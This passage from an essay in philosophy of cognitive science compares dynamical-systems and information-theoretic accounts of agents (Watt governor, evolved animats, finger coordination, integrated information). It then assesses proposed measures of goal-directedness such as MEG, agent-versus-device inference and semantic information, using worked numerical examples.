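This bears on R, which counts information that internal states carry about the world. But the philosopher William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that van Gelder's own explanation relies on the angle standing in for the speed. The governor's three parts work on different principles. Steam pressure and load set the flywheel's speed, centrifugal force turns that speed into an angle, and a linkage turns the angle into a valve opening. Bechtel says we understand why the mechanism works only when we see that the valve uses the angle in this way.

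Bechtel holds that a representation needs a user as well as a correlation with the thing represented. A mercury column covaries with temperature, but that alone does not make it a representation. Something can also represent a state of affairs that it rarely or never tracks. An alarm for radiation leaks still represents leaks even if it has only ever given false alarms. R has no term for a user, so it would count a fact stored in a unit that no other unit reads, provided the experimenter included that unit in the calculation.

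Information scores would have the same problem with a perfect governor as with a perfect thermostat. The mutual information between arm angle and engine speed would be zero, because neither would ever change.

Van Gelder took different positions on how computers relate to dynamical systems. In *The Proper Treatment of Cognition*, van Gelder (1992) accepts Marco Giunti's demonstration that computational systems are special cases of dynamical ones. Even a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, moves through a state space in small, discrete steps. He concludes that researchers differ over which kind of dynamical system suits cognition and which concepts to use in describing it. But in 1995 he and Robert Port called dynamical and computational systems "fundamentally different kinds of systems", in a passage Bechtel quotes.

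On the 1992 view, a Markov brain is a dynamical system too. If its gates are noiseless and its sensors stay constant, each of its finitely many states has exactly one successor, so every path ends in an attractor, which is either a single state or a repeating cycle. Researchers could work out these attractors for the animats whose Φ they have already computed. A dynamical account of an animat need not replace its information scores, and the two might explain each other.

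### Catching the smaller object

Randall Beer and Paul Williams tested this idea in a 2015 paper. They evolved simulated agents with small neural networks to compare the sizes of two falling objects, then analysed the same agent separately with information theory and dynamical systems theory.

In each trial, the agent first watches an object, the cue, fall towards it. Then a second object, the probe, falls, and the agent must catch it if it is smaller than the cue and avoid it otherwise. The agent therefore has to keep some trace of the cue until the probe arrives. Candadai and Izquierdo gave their evolved and shuffled networks the same kind of task, but the networks had no body.

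For the informational analysis, Beer and Williams ran many trials and calculated, moment by moment, how much information each neuron's state carried about the objects' sizes. This let them follow the information about the cue as it moved among the neurons and see which ones still held it when the first stage ended. For the second stage, they traced how information about the cue and the probe combined into information about which was larger.

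That last quantity differs from the other two because no neuron can carry much of it before the probe appears. Suppose the probe is always one size larger or one size smaller than the cue, with equal probability. Knowing the cue exactly then gives zero information about the right answer, so a neuron that carries the full 1 bit must have combined the cue with the probe. The bit therefore appears when the network has made the comparison.

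The dynamical analysis follows the network's path through its state space in individual trials. Each cue leaves the network in a somewhat different state, so the paths enter the second stage at different places. Early in the probe's fall, they all head towards a single attractor. Later, two attractors replace it, one for catching and one for avoiding, and the paths split into two groups. A change in the number or type of attractors is called a bifurcation.

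A one-variable equation gives an idea of how such a split works, though the agent's network is more complicated:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx - x^3$$

While $r$ is negative, the only attractor is $x = 0$. When $r$ becomes positive, zero starts to repel, and two attractors appear at $\sqrt{r}$ and $-\sqrt{r}$. A path slightly above zero at that moment goes to $\sqrt{r}$, and one slightly below goes to $-\sqrt{r}$. If $x$ is slightly positive when the probe is smaller than the cue and slightly negative when it is larger, the split turns a tiny difference into two clearly separate responses.

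The timing of the split matters because, with $r = -1$, a small difference shrinks to about 5% of its size in three units of time. If the split came much later, the slightest noise could decide the response. Without noise, the sign of $x$ determines the answer from the start, so its mutual information with the answer is 1 bit throughout. The informational description would therefore include no event at the split, although the agent could hardly act on the difference before then. With noise, or with measurements of limited precision, the information would rise as the paths separated.

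Beer and Williams found a correspondence of this sort in their agent. One neuron carried the most information about relative size during the period when the catching and avoiding paths were furthest apart. They proposed a framework for relating the dynamical and informational accounts directly, rather than concluding that the first makes the second redundant. In this framework, information theory shows how task-relevant information flows and combines, and dynamical analysis shows the geometry and timing of the decision. In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, a talk about the work, Beer calls the two theories "distinct mathematical lenses" that anyone can apply to any system, and says that asking which is right is the wrong question.

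Both dynamical and informational analyses can include the body and environment as well as the brain. Beer reports that this task produces both largely disembodied solutions and strongly embodied ones, which rely on the body and its movements. According to *Information theoretic analysis of computational models* (2021), some agents that Williams and colleagues evolved for such a task in 2008 stored information in the environment. An agent could do this, for instance, by moving further to one side after a large cue than after a small one, so that its position records the cue's size. A score computed from the brain's units alone would not capture that memory, but an informational analysis that included the agent's position would.

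### What a single number leaves out

Beer and Williams used mutual information to trace a process through time, neuron by neuron. The animat studies mostly use one number for a whole brain, averaged over everything the animat did. A sharper criticism of these studies is that such an average does not show how behaviour recovers from a disturbance or why it heads where it does.

This criticism goes further than those dynamicists have made. Van Gelder objected to representation. Michael Wheeler, in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, argued for understanding cognition as movement through the state space of certain non-computational systems, and thought the best reasons came from research on agents embedded in a world. James Thorniley comes closest to criticising scores, in a University of Sussex thesis. Thorniley doubts that there is any proper measure of the strength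 of an influence, but would keep information theory as a way to test whether a causal link exists. Even that test can mislead, because an influence that passes along a chain of variables can be easier to detect at the two ends than in the middle.

The movement of two index fingers gives a good example of what a dynamical model can say about recovery. People who wag both fingers slowly can do it in two stable ways, in phase, with both pointing inwards and then both outwards, or in antiphase, like windscreen wipers. At high speed only the first is stable. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, discusses the standard model, which Haken, Kelso and Bunz published in 1985:

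$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = -a\sin\varphi - 2b\sin 2\varphi$$

Here $\varphi$ is the phase difference between the fingers, 0° for in-phase and 180° for antiphase movement, and $b/a$ falls as the fingers speed up. Near 0°, a small deviation decays at rate $4b + a$. Near 180° the rate is $4b - a$, so the antiphase pattern is stable only while $b/a$ is above 0.25. The boundary between the two basins lies where $\cos\varphi = -a/4b$.

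| | Slow fingers ($b = a$) | Faster fingers ($b = 0.3a$) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate, in phase | $5a$ | $2.2a$ |
| Recovery rate, antiphase | $3a$ | $0.2a$ |
| Largest push from which antiphase recovers | about 75° | about 34° |

Lee and McShea call this kind of return persistence. The model predicts how quickly each pattern recovers from a push and how hard a push it can withstand. It also predicts that a person who has switched to the in-phase pattern at high speed will stay in it after slowing down.

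Compare this with predictive information. Let $x_t$ be an agent's distance from a target, and suppose that at each step it keeps a fraction $a$ of that distance and noise adds a little more:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \text{noise}$$

If the noise follows a bell curve, the information that one position gives about the next is

$$I(x_t : x_{t+1}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-a^2)$$

| Fraction of the distance kept, $a$ | Share of a push left after three steps | Predictive information |
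|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.21 bits |
| 0.9 | 73% | 1.20 bits |
| 0.99 | 97% | 2.83 bits |

The agent that recovers fastest gets the lowest score. An agent with $a = -0.9$, which overshoots the target every time, gets the same score as one with $a = 0.9$, which approaches it gradually. The score also cannot depend on where the agent is going, because moving the target ten metres to the left does not change the formula.

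These results count against reading predictive information as a grade of persistence, but it can still be informative about persistence. Anyone who knows that the agent follows this rule can calculate the size of $a$ from the score. A researcher could also measure how much an agent's later positions reveal about the direction in which it was pushed, which would fall as the agent recovered. The problem therefore lies partly in the choice of variables and in averaging over undisturbed behaviour, neither of which information theory requires.

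The formula doesn't depend on which state is the target, and this is harder to fix, because mutual information depends only on how reliably states occur together. A dynamical account does specify a location, the attractor, but an attractor need not be a goal. A marble in a bowl has an attractor at the bottom, and a dynamical model can describe its motion fully, but the marble isn't pursuing a goal.

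### What the equations leave out

Critics of van Gelder have made several points that narrow the gap between the two kinds of account. One is that a dynamical model idealises nature, as an information measure does. Philosophers point out that the governor's equation treats the engine's speed $\omega$ as a constant, although the device's purpose is to change it. The speed varies only in a second equation, which describes the engine. The model is used by holding the speed fixed, working out where the arms would settle, and then letting the speed change.

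Beer and Williams do the same, and call it a quasistatic approximation. Their agent's sensory input changes throughout the probe's fall, partly because the agent moves. To find the attractors, they hold the input fixed at each instant and calculate where the network would go. The bifurcation is a feature of the resulting series of snapshots. The agent never needs to reach either attractor, and reaching one could even slow its response to what comes next.

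The division between agent and environment is also a choice. Beer and Williams could have written a single system of equations for both, but they split it in two to make the decision easier to see. So a critic cannot fault only the informational analysis for imposing a boundary between brain and world, since the dynamical one does too.

The two analyses also differ in what they apply to. A path belongs to one trial, while mutual information depends on how a neuron's state varies across many trials, so a single trial has none. This makes it hard to regard either description as a simplified version of the other.

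Smooth equations can also contain the discrete steps that van Gelder thought foreign to them. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer showed this in 2007 with agents that had up to six neurons. One smell predicted edible food and another predicted inedible food, and each agent had to open its mouth only for the edible kind. The smells sometimes swapped meanings without warning, and the agent had to learn this from the reinforcement it got after eating.

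The simplest successful agents had three neurons. When the researchers recorded an agent's state at the end of each smell and each reinforcement signal, the states fell into a few separate clusters. Treating each cluster as a single state gave a small finite-state machine with two cycles of behaviour, one for each meaning of the smells, and negative reinforcement moved the agent from one cycle to the other. The researchers warn that this machine summarises the agent's normal operation and is not equivalent to its dynamics. But it gives a brief description of what the agent has learned, which the paths of the three neurons alone do not.

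The philosopher Manuel de Pinedo and the computer scientist Jason Noble press this point in *Mind/body problems?*, a commentary on an earlier paper by Beer (2003). Beer analysed an evolved agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds, and found nothing in it that resembled a representation of either shape. De Pinedo and Noble welcome this result but point out that Beer needs the words "circle" and "diamond" to say what his equations explain. They think anyone who had only the equations would find it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to see that all of this complexity served to catch circles.

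They conclude that cognitive science needs both levels, and that describing behaviour in terms of circles and diamonds does not commit anyone to representations inside the head. They treat knowledge and meaning as features of the agent and its surroundings together. The difficulty for purposive behaviour is that the experimenter, who selected the agent for catching circles, supplies this description. Marstaller and colleagues likewise chose which features of the world R counts.

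That may overstate the problem. Someone who did not know the selection rule could start the agent in many positions, drop many shapes, and notice that it ends up under the circles. They could even do this on paper with the coupled equations. They would learn where the behaviour leads, from how many starting points it gets there, and how large a disturbance it can recover from, which is what persistence and plasticity require. The dynamical account is at its best here, but the investigator still has to supply the category "circle" by trying circles.

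Zednik raises a related worry about the finger-wagging model. Its variables are features of the movement itself, so it may only describe what it is supposed to explain. It predicts that a disturbed pattern will return, but it doesn't show why fingers obey the equation or which other systems would. Zednik thinks Beer's account of the 2003 agent avoids this problem because it describes a mechanism whose parts lie in the brain, the body and the environment. If so, a dynamical account of behaviour counts as an explanation by the same standard as any other account of a mechanism.

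Beer no longer defends dynamics in general. In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* (2023), he argues that the concept of a dynamical system is "too weak" to be a theory by itself, and he sketches a more specific framework that draws on embodiment, neuroscience, artificial life and other fields. This fits van Gelder's 1992 view that computers are dynamical systems. If the category includes governors, animats and Turing machines, belonging to it cannot show which of them has a purpose.

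In *On What Makes Certain Dynamical Systems Cognitive*, Barandiaran and Moreno grant that dynamical models have taught researchers a lot about how cognitive agents work. But they argue that finding a bifurcation in a model of a decision does not show what makes a system cognitive, because bifurcations can also occur in models of chemical reactions or economies. They think attempts to define purpose by behaviour have the same problem.

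In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, early figures in cybernetics, defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that an observer may interpret as directed to a final condition. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected that every machine's final condition is to fall apart, so by this definition falling apart would be its main purpose. The same objection applies to treating attractors as goals. If an agent's goal is the state its dynamics eventually lead to, then every animal's goal is to be dead. A defender would have to specify the time span and the range of conditions over which an attractor counts as a goal, and a purely dynamical description gives no reason to prefer the span of a hunt to the span of a lifetime.

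Barandiaran and Moreno also reject the idea that selection supplies the purpose. They argue that people could breed or build cars for their colour, but a red car would not have the purpose of pleasing its owner. The same argument applies to evolved animats, whose fitness reflects what an experimenter wanted. A selected trait matters to an agent's purposes only through how it works in the agent now.

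Their alternative starts from self-maintenance, as Moreno's work with Mossio does, but adds a second level of norms for cognitive purposes, because an agent can fail at what it is trying to do without its body suffering. They find these norms in habits of sensing and moving that depend on one another for their stability, together with a process that compensates when something threatens this network of habits. Compensation and stability are dynamical notions, so the account still relies on dynamics. But it cannot yet grade goal-directedness, because it does not say how many such habits an agent needs or how strongly they must depend on each other.

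### Integration in a coupled system

Integrated information theory also aims to identify which parts of the world form a unit, and Miguel Aguilera and Ezequiel Di Paolo have studied this question in models of coupled agents and environments. *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (2018) sets out their method, which applies to systems with so many components that a description of their average behaviour is exact. The method therefore avoids the search through millions of divisions that limits calculations of Φ to small brains, but it requires very uniform networks.

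Their first agent is a large group of units that influence one another with strength $J_{AA}$. It acts on an environment and the environment acts back, with strengths $J_{EA}$ and $J_{AE}$. The environment's units do not influence one another. What matters for the behaviour of the whole is the sum

$$J_{AA} + J_{AE}J_{EA}$$

The first part is feedback inside the agent, and the second is feedback through the world. When their sum reaches a critical value, the collective behaviour changes in kind, as when cooling iron becomes magnetic. Aguilera and Di Paolo found that integrated information grows without limit as the system approaches that value.

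They then compared the integration of the agent alone with that of the agent and environment together. Near the critical point, the agent alone was more integrated when its connections with the environment were weak, and the whole system was more integrated when they were strong. The theory defines the unit as the most integrated set of elements, so the unit's boundary moves outwards as the connections strengthen.

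A second model, in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018), divides the agent into sensors and motors. With a coupling strength of 0.8, the agent's sensors and motors together formed the most integrated unit. With 1.2, the most integrated unit near the critical point included the environment, and the agent alone was the most integrated unit only when another connection strength was large.

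Aguilera and Di Paolo's calculation includes feedback loops through the environment, which answers the complaint that Φ leaves out the feedback a homing torpedo gets through the water. But the result may be a problem for using Φ to identify agents. An agent that engages closely with its surroundings stops being a unit on its own, and a torpedo has to do so to stay on target.

A high value near a critical point is also a poor sign of persistence. In the simplest model of this type, the average activity $m$ of the units follows

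$$m_{t+1} = \tanh(K m_t)$$

and the critical point is $K = 1$. For smaller values, a small disturbance shrinks by the factor $K$ at every step. At $K = 0.5$ half of it has gone after one step, whereas at $K = 0.99$ losing half takes about 69 steps. Systems close to such a transition recover slowly in general, and this is where Aguilera and Di Paolo's integrated information is largest. Slow recovery can be useful to an agent that has to hold on to a faint signal. An agent that has to get back on course needs the disturbance to die away, and among the systems in these models the best integrated would take the longest to do it.

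## Can a measure grade goal-directedness without naming a goal?

An agent can correct its course only if it has a goal, and none of the information scores described so far includes one. A very small world shows how this omission affects a score.

### Toward the light and away from it

A light appears to an agent's left or right with equal probability. The agent's only sensor detects which side the light is on, and the agent then moves left or right. One agent always moves toward the light, another always moves away, and a third moves toward it 90% of the time.

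| Agent | Reaches the light | Sensorimotor information |
|---|---|---|
| Always toward | 100% | 1 bit |
| Always away | 0% | 1 bit |
| Toward, 90% of the time | 90% | 0.53 bit |

The agent that never reaches the light ties with the one that always does, and it scores nearly twice as much as the one that usually does. The reason is visible in the formula for mutual information:

$$I(S:A)=\sum_{s,a} p(s,a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s,a)}{p(s)\,p(a)}$$

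Each combination of a sensor reading $s$ and a move $a$ contributes one term to the total. Swapping the wires to the two motors turns the seeking agent into the fleeing one, but it only reorders the terms, so the total stays the same.

LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, built pairs of controllers like this, with identical information profiles and opposite results. They also proved that success at this kind of task requires some information, provided that the challenges are unpredictable, call for different responses and have no other route to the output. In the light world, reaching the light 90% of the time takes at least 0.53 bit, exactly what the third agent has. An agent therefore needs a minimum score to succeed, but a high score doesn't guarantee that it will. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing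 Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) also offers its measure only as a necessary condition.

The tie depends on both agents getting the same sensor readings. In a closed loop, where an agent's moves affect what it senses next, their readings can differ. Suppose the light sits between two cells of a long straight track and each agent keeps moving. The seeker reaches the light, overshoots and turns back, so its reading alternates and it keeps scoring 1 bit. The fleeing agent keeps moving away from the light, so its reading never changes and it scores zero over a long run.

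A different track reverses this result, which looks like a point in favour of the score. If the ends of the track are joined into a ring and the seeker stops when it touches the light, the seeker's reading stays constant and its score falls to zero. The fleeing agent ends up on the far side, where the shorter way to the light keeps switching between left and right, and it scores 1 bit. The scores differ because the agents spend their time in different places, and neither score can be used to tell which agent was seeking the light.

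### Is running away a goal too?

Someone could reply that the tie is correct. A cockroach that runs from light is as goal-directed as a moth that flies to it, so perhaps the score measures how strongly an agent pursues a goal, whatever the goal is. On this reading, 0.53 bit is a fair score for an agent that wavers.

The two-sided world is too small to test this reply. With two sensor readings and two possible moves, there are only four fixed wirings: toward, away, always left and always right. So any fixed wiring that responds to the sensor is a seeker or a fleer. If a coin toss fixes the move for each reading, the device has a 50% chance of scoring a full bit.

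Suppose the light can appear in any of eight directions and the agent can move in any of eight. An agent that always heads for the light has 3 bits of sensorimotor information. Now consider a device with no purpose, whose move for each direction of the light was chosen at random and then fixed. It might always go west when the light is north, for example. On average, such a device heads for the light in one of the eight cases. Yet its sensorimotor information averages about 2.25 bits, the same as that of an agent that heads for the light 90% of the time and otherwise moves in a random wrong direction.

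A defender could insist that the random device also has a goal, if an odd one, and this is hard to refute. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that every system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal. A thermostat stuck at 20° can be described as wanting 20°, and a rock as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. The paper cites a classic result from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers goals from behaviour: a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does.

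If odd goals count as goals, the score grades only how reliably moves depend on readings. Otherwise, someone has to say which outcomes can be goals. Three kinds of measure restrict the possible goals in different ways.

### Predicting moves from a stated goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's test, whether assuming a goal helps to predict behaviour, into a number called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The calculation has four steps:

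1. State the goal as a utility function $U$, which gives a value to each outcome.
2. For every level of success that an agent could have at $U$, find the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation.
3. From these policies, choose the one that best predicts what the agent actually does.
4. Compare its predictions with blind guessing.

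In symbols,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi'$ ranges over the policies from step 2, $D$ is a decision with $|D|$ options, and $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is whatever the decision depends on. The second step allows for incompetence, so an agent does not have to be optimal to count as directed. In MacDermott and colleagues' own example, a mouse that moves toward some cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bit, and a mouse that always does so scores 1 bit. (They use natural logarithms, which give 0.19 and 0.69.)

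In the two-sided light world, with reaching the light as the goal, MEG is 1, 1 and 0.53 bits, the same as sensorimotor information. Naming the goal doesn't distinguish the seeker from the fleer here, because an agent that always does the worst thing possible is as predictable from the goal as one that always does the best. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest making the score negative for any agent that does worse than chance, which would give the fleer −1. They leave the sign out for simplicity.

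With eight directions the gain is much clearer. The last column below gives results with the goal left partly open. The utility function can be any that depends only on the angle between the agent's move and the light, and the one that best predicts the moves is used.

| Agent | Reaches the light | Sensorimotor information | MEG, goal is the light | MEG, any utility function over the angle to the light |
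|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always toward | 100% | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Toward, 90% of the time | 90% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Always directly away | 0% | 3 | 0.19 | 3 |
| Wired at random (average) | 12.5% | 2.25 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

The random device's score drops from level with the 90% seeker's to almost zero. The fleer gets 0.19 bit because knowing that it never approaches the light rules out one move in eight.

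The last column is the best version of the reply about the cockroach. The seeker and the fleer score equally and the random device scores lower, even though the measure doesn't specify a direction for either the seeker or the fleer. But this works only because every candidate goal is about the angle to the light.

If any combination of light direction and move counts as a possible goal, every fixed wiring gets the full 3 bits, even that of a device that always goes north. MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that, with a rich enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally directed toward its own actions. A researcher can grade the degree of goal-directedness without specifying the goal, but only within a named class of outcomes.

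MEG also has a property that sensorimotor information lacks. It is zero for any goal that the agent's decisions cannot affect.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent toward it. The score fell toward zero as they made the policy more random. It also fell when they widened the goal from one square to four, even for optimal policies, because doing well at an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. So MEG depends on the task as well as the policy. A perfect seeker gets 1 bit in the two-sided world and 3 bits in the eight-sided one, but we can't tell from the formula whether it is three times as goal-directed in the second.

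The method has other limitations. It requires running alternative policies in the agent's world, so recordings alone are not enough. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early move sends them to different places, as on the straight track and the ring. Means can also be hard to tell from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer one. An animat that could influence its progress down the corridor only through its position at the next step would therefore score at least as high for that position as for its progress.

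A successor, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), applies a similar idea to AI agents built on language models, comparing each move in a grid with the optimal policy for reaching the goal. The share of optimal moves fell as the grids grew larger and the obstacles denser, and distance to the goal mattered only in the larger grids. The fall could mean that the agents pursued the goal less strongly or that they navigated less well. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by estimating an agent's capabilities and comparing its behaviour with the best it could do with them.

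### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask whether a goal explains behaviour better than a mechanical rule does. They draw up a list of goals, each of which an agent might pursue with occasional errors, and a list of devices, which are rules that turn inputs into outputs. Starting from even odds, the probability that a system is an agent, given its observed moves $y$, is

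$$P(\text{agent}\mid y)=\frac{M_g(y)}{M_g(y)+M_d(y)}$$

where $M_g$ is the average probability of those moves over the list of goals and $M_d$ the average over the list of devices.

A simplified version works well in the light world. The goals are "toward" and "directly away", and the devices are all the fixed wirings. With two sides there are four wirings. Once an observer has seen the seeker respond to both sides, the odds in favour of agency are 1/2 to 1/4, or 2 to 1, so the probability that it is an agent is only two thirds. With eight directions there are nearly 17 million wirings, and the odds rise to about 8 million to one. The result is the same for the fleer. A random device almost always matches neither goal, so it is classified as a device.

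This also explains why Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in treating a thermostat as a borderline case. Its rule and its goal are about equally short to describe. A program that plays Go well is easier to describe by its goal than by its millions of weights, even if it only reacts to the board.

The test case was a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons, which were the only candidate goals. The devices could respond to their last move and to whatever was in front of them. The numbers below are negative log probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

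| Path | Best device account | Best agent account | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | device (92%) |

The verdicts match intuition, but the odds measure the strength of the evidence for agency, not the degree of goal-directedness. The triangle that took the long way round gets odds of about 98,000 to one, and the one that went straight to its balloon gets about 940 to one, because a longer path to a balloon that is harder to reach provides more evidence. An observer who watched a weakly goal-directed agent for long enough could become almost certain that it was an agent.

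The result also depends on the lists. Another triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to a second. Without a provision for changing goals, the device account won, scoring 64.49 against the agent account's 92.14 (lower is better). Adding that provision brought the agent account's score down to 30.30, and it won easily.

A universal list of all computable devices does not remove the choice. Such a list includes programs that imitate agents, so an agent can never outscore the devices by more than a fixed amount, set by the length of the imitating program. Penalising slow programs avoids that limit, but the penalty on devices may then be so large that everything looks like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising the goals as well to compensate.

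Two later papers take a more general approach, but it doesn't determine which systems are agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) works out mathematically what it means to treat a system as if it had goals and beliefs, and includes thermostats whether or not they are "truly" agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) does this using only a system's external behaviour, and stresses that the same system usually has many such interpretations.

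### Information that keeps a system going

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object to any measure that uses an assigned goal, because the information then has meaning for the scientist and not for the system. They look for a goal that belongs to the system itself and choose its continued existence. They measure existence with a viability function, for which they use negative entropy:

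$$V(p)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Here $p$ is the probability distribution over the system's states at some later time. A living thing must stay within a tiny fraction of the states its matter could be in, so its entropy must be kept low.

They then scramble the correlations between the system and its surroundings, let the world run on, and compare the outcomes:

$$\Delta V=V(p_{\text{actual}})-V(p_{\text{scrambled}})$$

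The value of a system's information about its environment is how much less viable the system becomes when that information is scrambled. Birds that remember where they hid food will starve more often if moved to a random forest, so their information has a high value. Swapping rocks between fields doesn't make them crumble any faster, so their information has almost no value. The amount of semantic information is a separate quantity, the fewest bits of correlation that would preserve the system's actual viability.

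Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example is a forager in the middle of a row of five places, one of which holds food. It knows which one, and so has 2.32 bits of information. It can eat from one place away, so if the food is in one of the middle three places, it doesn't matter which, and only 1.37 bits are semantic. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also model a forager that moves away from the food.

| | Moves toward food | Moves away from food |
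|---|---|---|
| Information about the food | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Semantic information | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Value of the information | +22.1 bits | −13.7 bits |

The amount of semantic information is again the same for the seeker and the fleer, since it counts bits that affect survival whether they help or harm. Only the value of the information distinguishes them, because the fleer would be better off without it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose grading autonomous agency by semantic information but leave open which of their measures to use. Grading pursuit would require the value, whose size depends on the model, in which death adds 100 bits of entropy.

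This approach uses a goal that applies to any physical system, and it detects information that a system uses badly. But survival is the only goal it covers. Seeking a light counts only if the light helps the agent survive, so the maze animats and the spawning salmon are as much a problem for this measure as for the account of goals as self-maintenance.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also concede that the scientist chooses the viability function. They defend their choice, low entropy, because it applies to everything from rocks to cities and because a system must survive to achieve almost any other goal. They add that scientists might one day derive the function from a system's dynamics. But low entropy is only a rough stand-in for survival. As they point out, a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could keep its viability score while turning into something else.

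*The Physics of Life* (2025), a review of later work, describes a threshold below which information has no semantic value, and discusses proposed experiments with flow reactors and synthetic cells. *Causal Leverage Density* (2024) does not use viability and instead measures how much erasing information changes a system's future path. This measure needs no goal, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish a system that seeks light from one that flees it, since erasing either one's information about the light changes where it goes.

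### In the eye of the beholder

All three approaches depend on something the investigator supplies. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a measurement shows only how well a system fits the model someone used to observe it.

Several of Rajcic and Søgaard's arguments describe cases that MEG handles badly. If there is no cheese in the mouse's world, all its moves are equally good, so a mouse searching hard gets the same score as one wandering at random. The same happens if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard say that this makes any agent goal-directed toward things it can't influence, but they acknowledge in a note that the score is zero in the case without cheese. A score of zero means no evidence of a goal, which is reasonable for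 the wandering mouse but wrong for the searching one, which resembles people looking for the Holy Grail. So MEG can fail to detect a goal that an agent is pursuing, but it doesn't attribute goals to every agent.

Their worry about granularity is more fundamental. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, anything yellow, or an end to its hunger. Each description predicts the same run. An experimenter can test some of these by swapping the cheese for something else yellow, but there is always a finer description that the experiments so far have not ruled out. This limits our ability to discover *the* goal of an agent. It is less damaging to a claim about how well one stated goal predicts behaviour, because several descriptions can predict the same behaviour well.

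They also consider two mice after the same cheese, each basing its move on the other's. A researcher then has to decide whether the mice are cooperating or competing, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. This matters for animats that evolve in groups, but a researcher can treat the rest of the group as part of each animat's environment, because the animats have a handful of units and do not reason about one another's reasoning.

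Looking inside the agent may not avoid these problems. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, keep Dennett's approach but train a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems can realise the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a second classifier, given the networks' weights, could not identify which task each had learned. This result is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera's method, which uses activity rather than weights. But the objection also applies to Φ, because equally fit animats can have very different wiring.

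The best answer to Rajcic and Søgaard is that a measure can be relative and still exact. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and neither is a matter of opinion. Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of agency likewise needs a reference frame. Their frame consists of a boundary around the system, a set of variables for deciding whether it causes its own actions, a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, and a standard for what counts as adapting.

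Everyone who takes the light as the goal and uses the same list of possible moves will get 2.25 bits for the 90% seeker and about 0.11 for the average random device. Some frames also suit an agent better than others. "It wants the light" predicts every move of the perfect seeker, while "it wants to get directly away from the light" predicts almost nothing, and that would be true even if nobody were watching. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to accepting this. They do not think the measures are misguided, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

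Researchers still disagree about whether anything privileges one frame over the rest. Abel and colleagues call the choice arbitrary, though they suggest predictive power as one possible way to choose. Kolchinsky and Wolpert hope to find a frame in the system's own dynamics. The comparison with speed is also incomplete, because physics has rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues leave the mathematics of their frames to future work. Without a conversion rule, 3 bits toward a light and 22 bits of viability cannot be put on a common scale.
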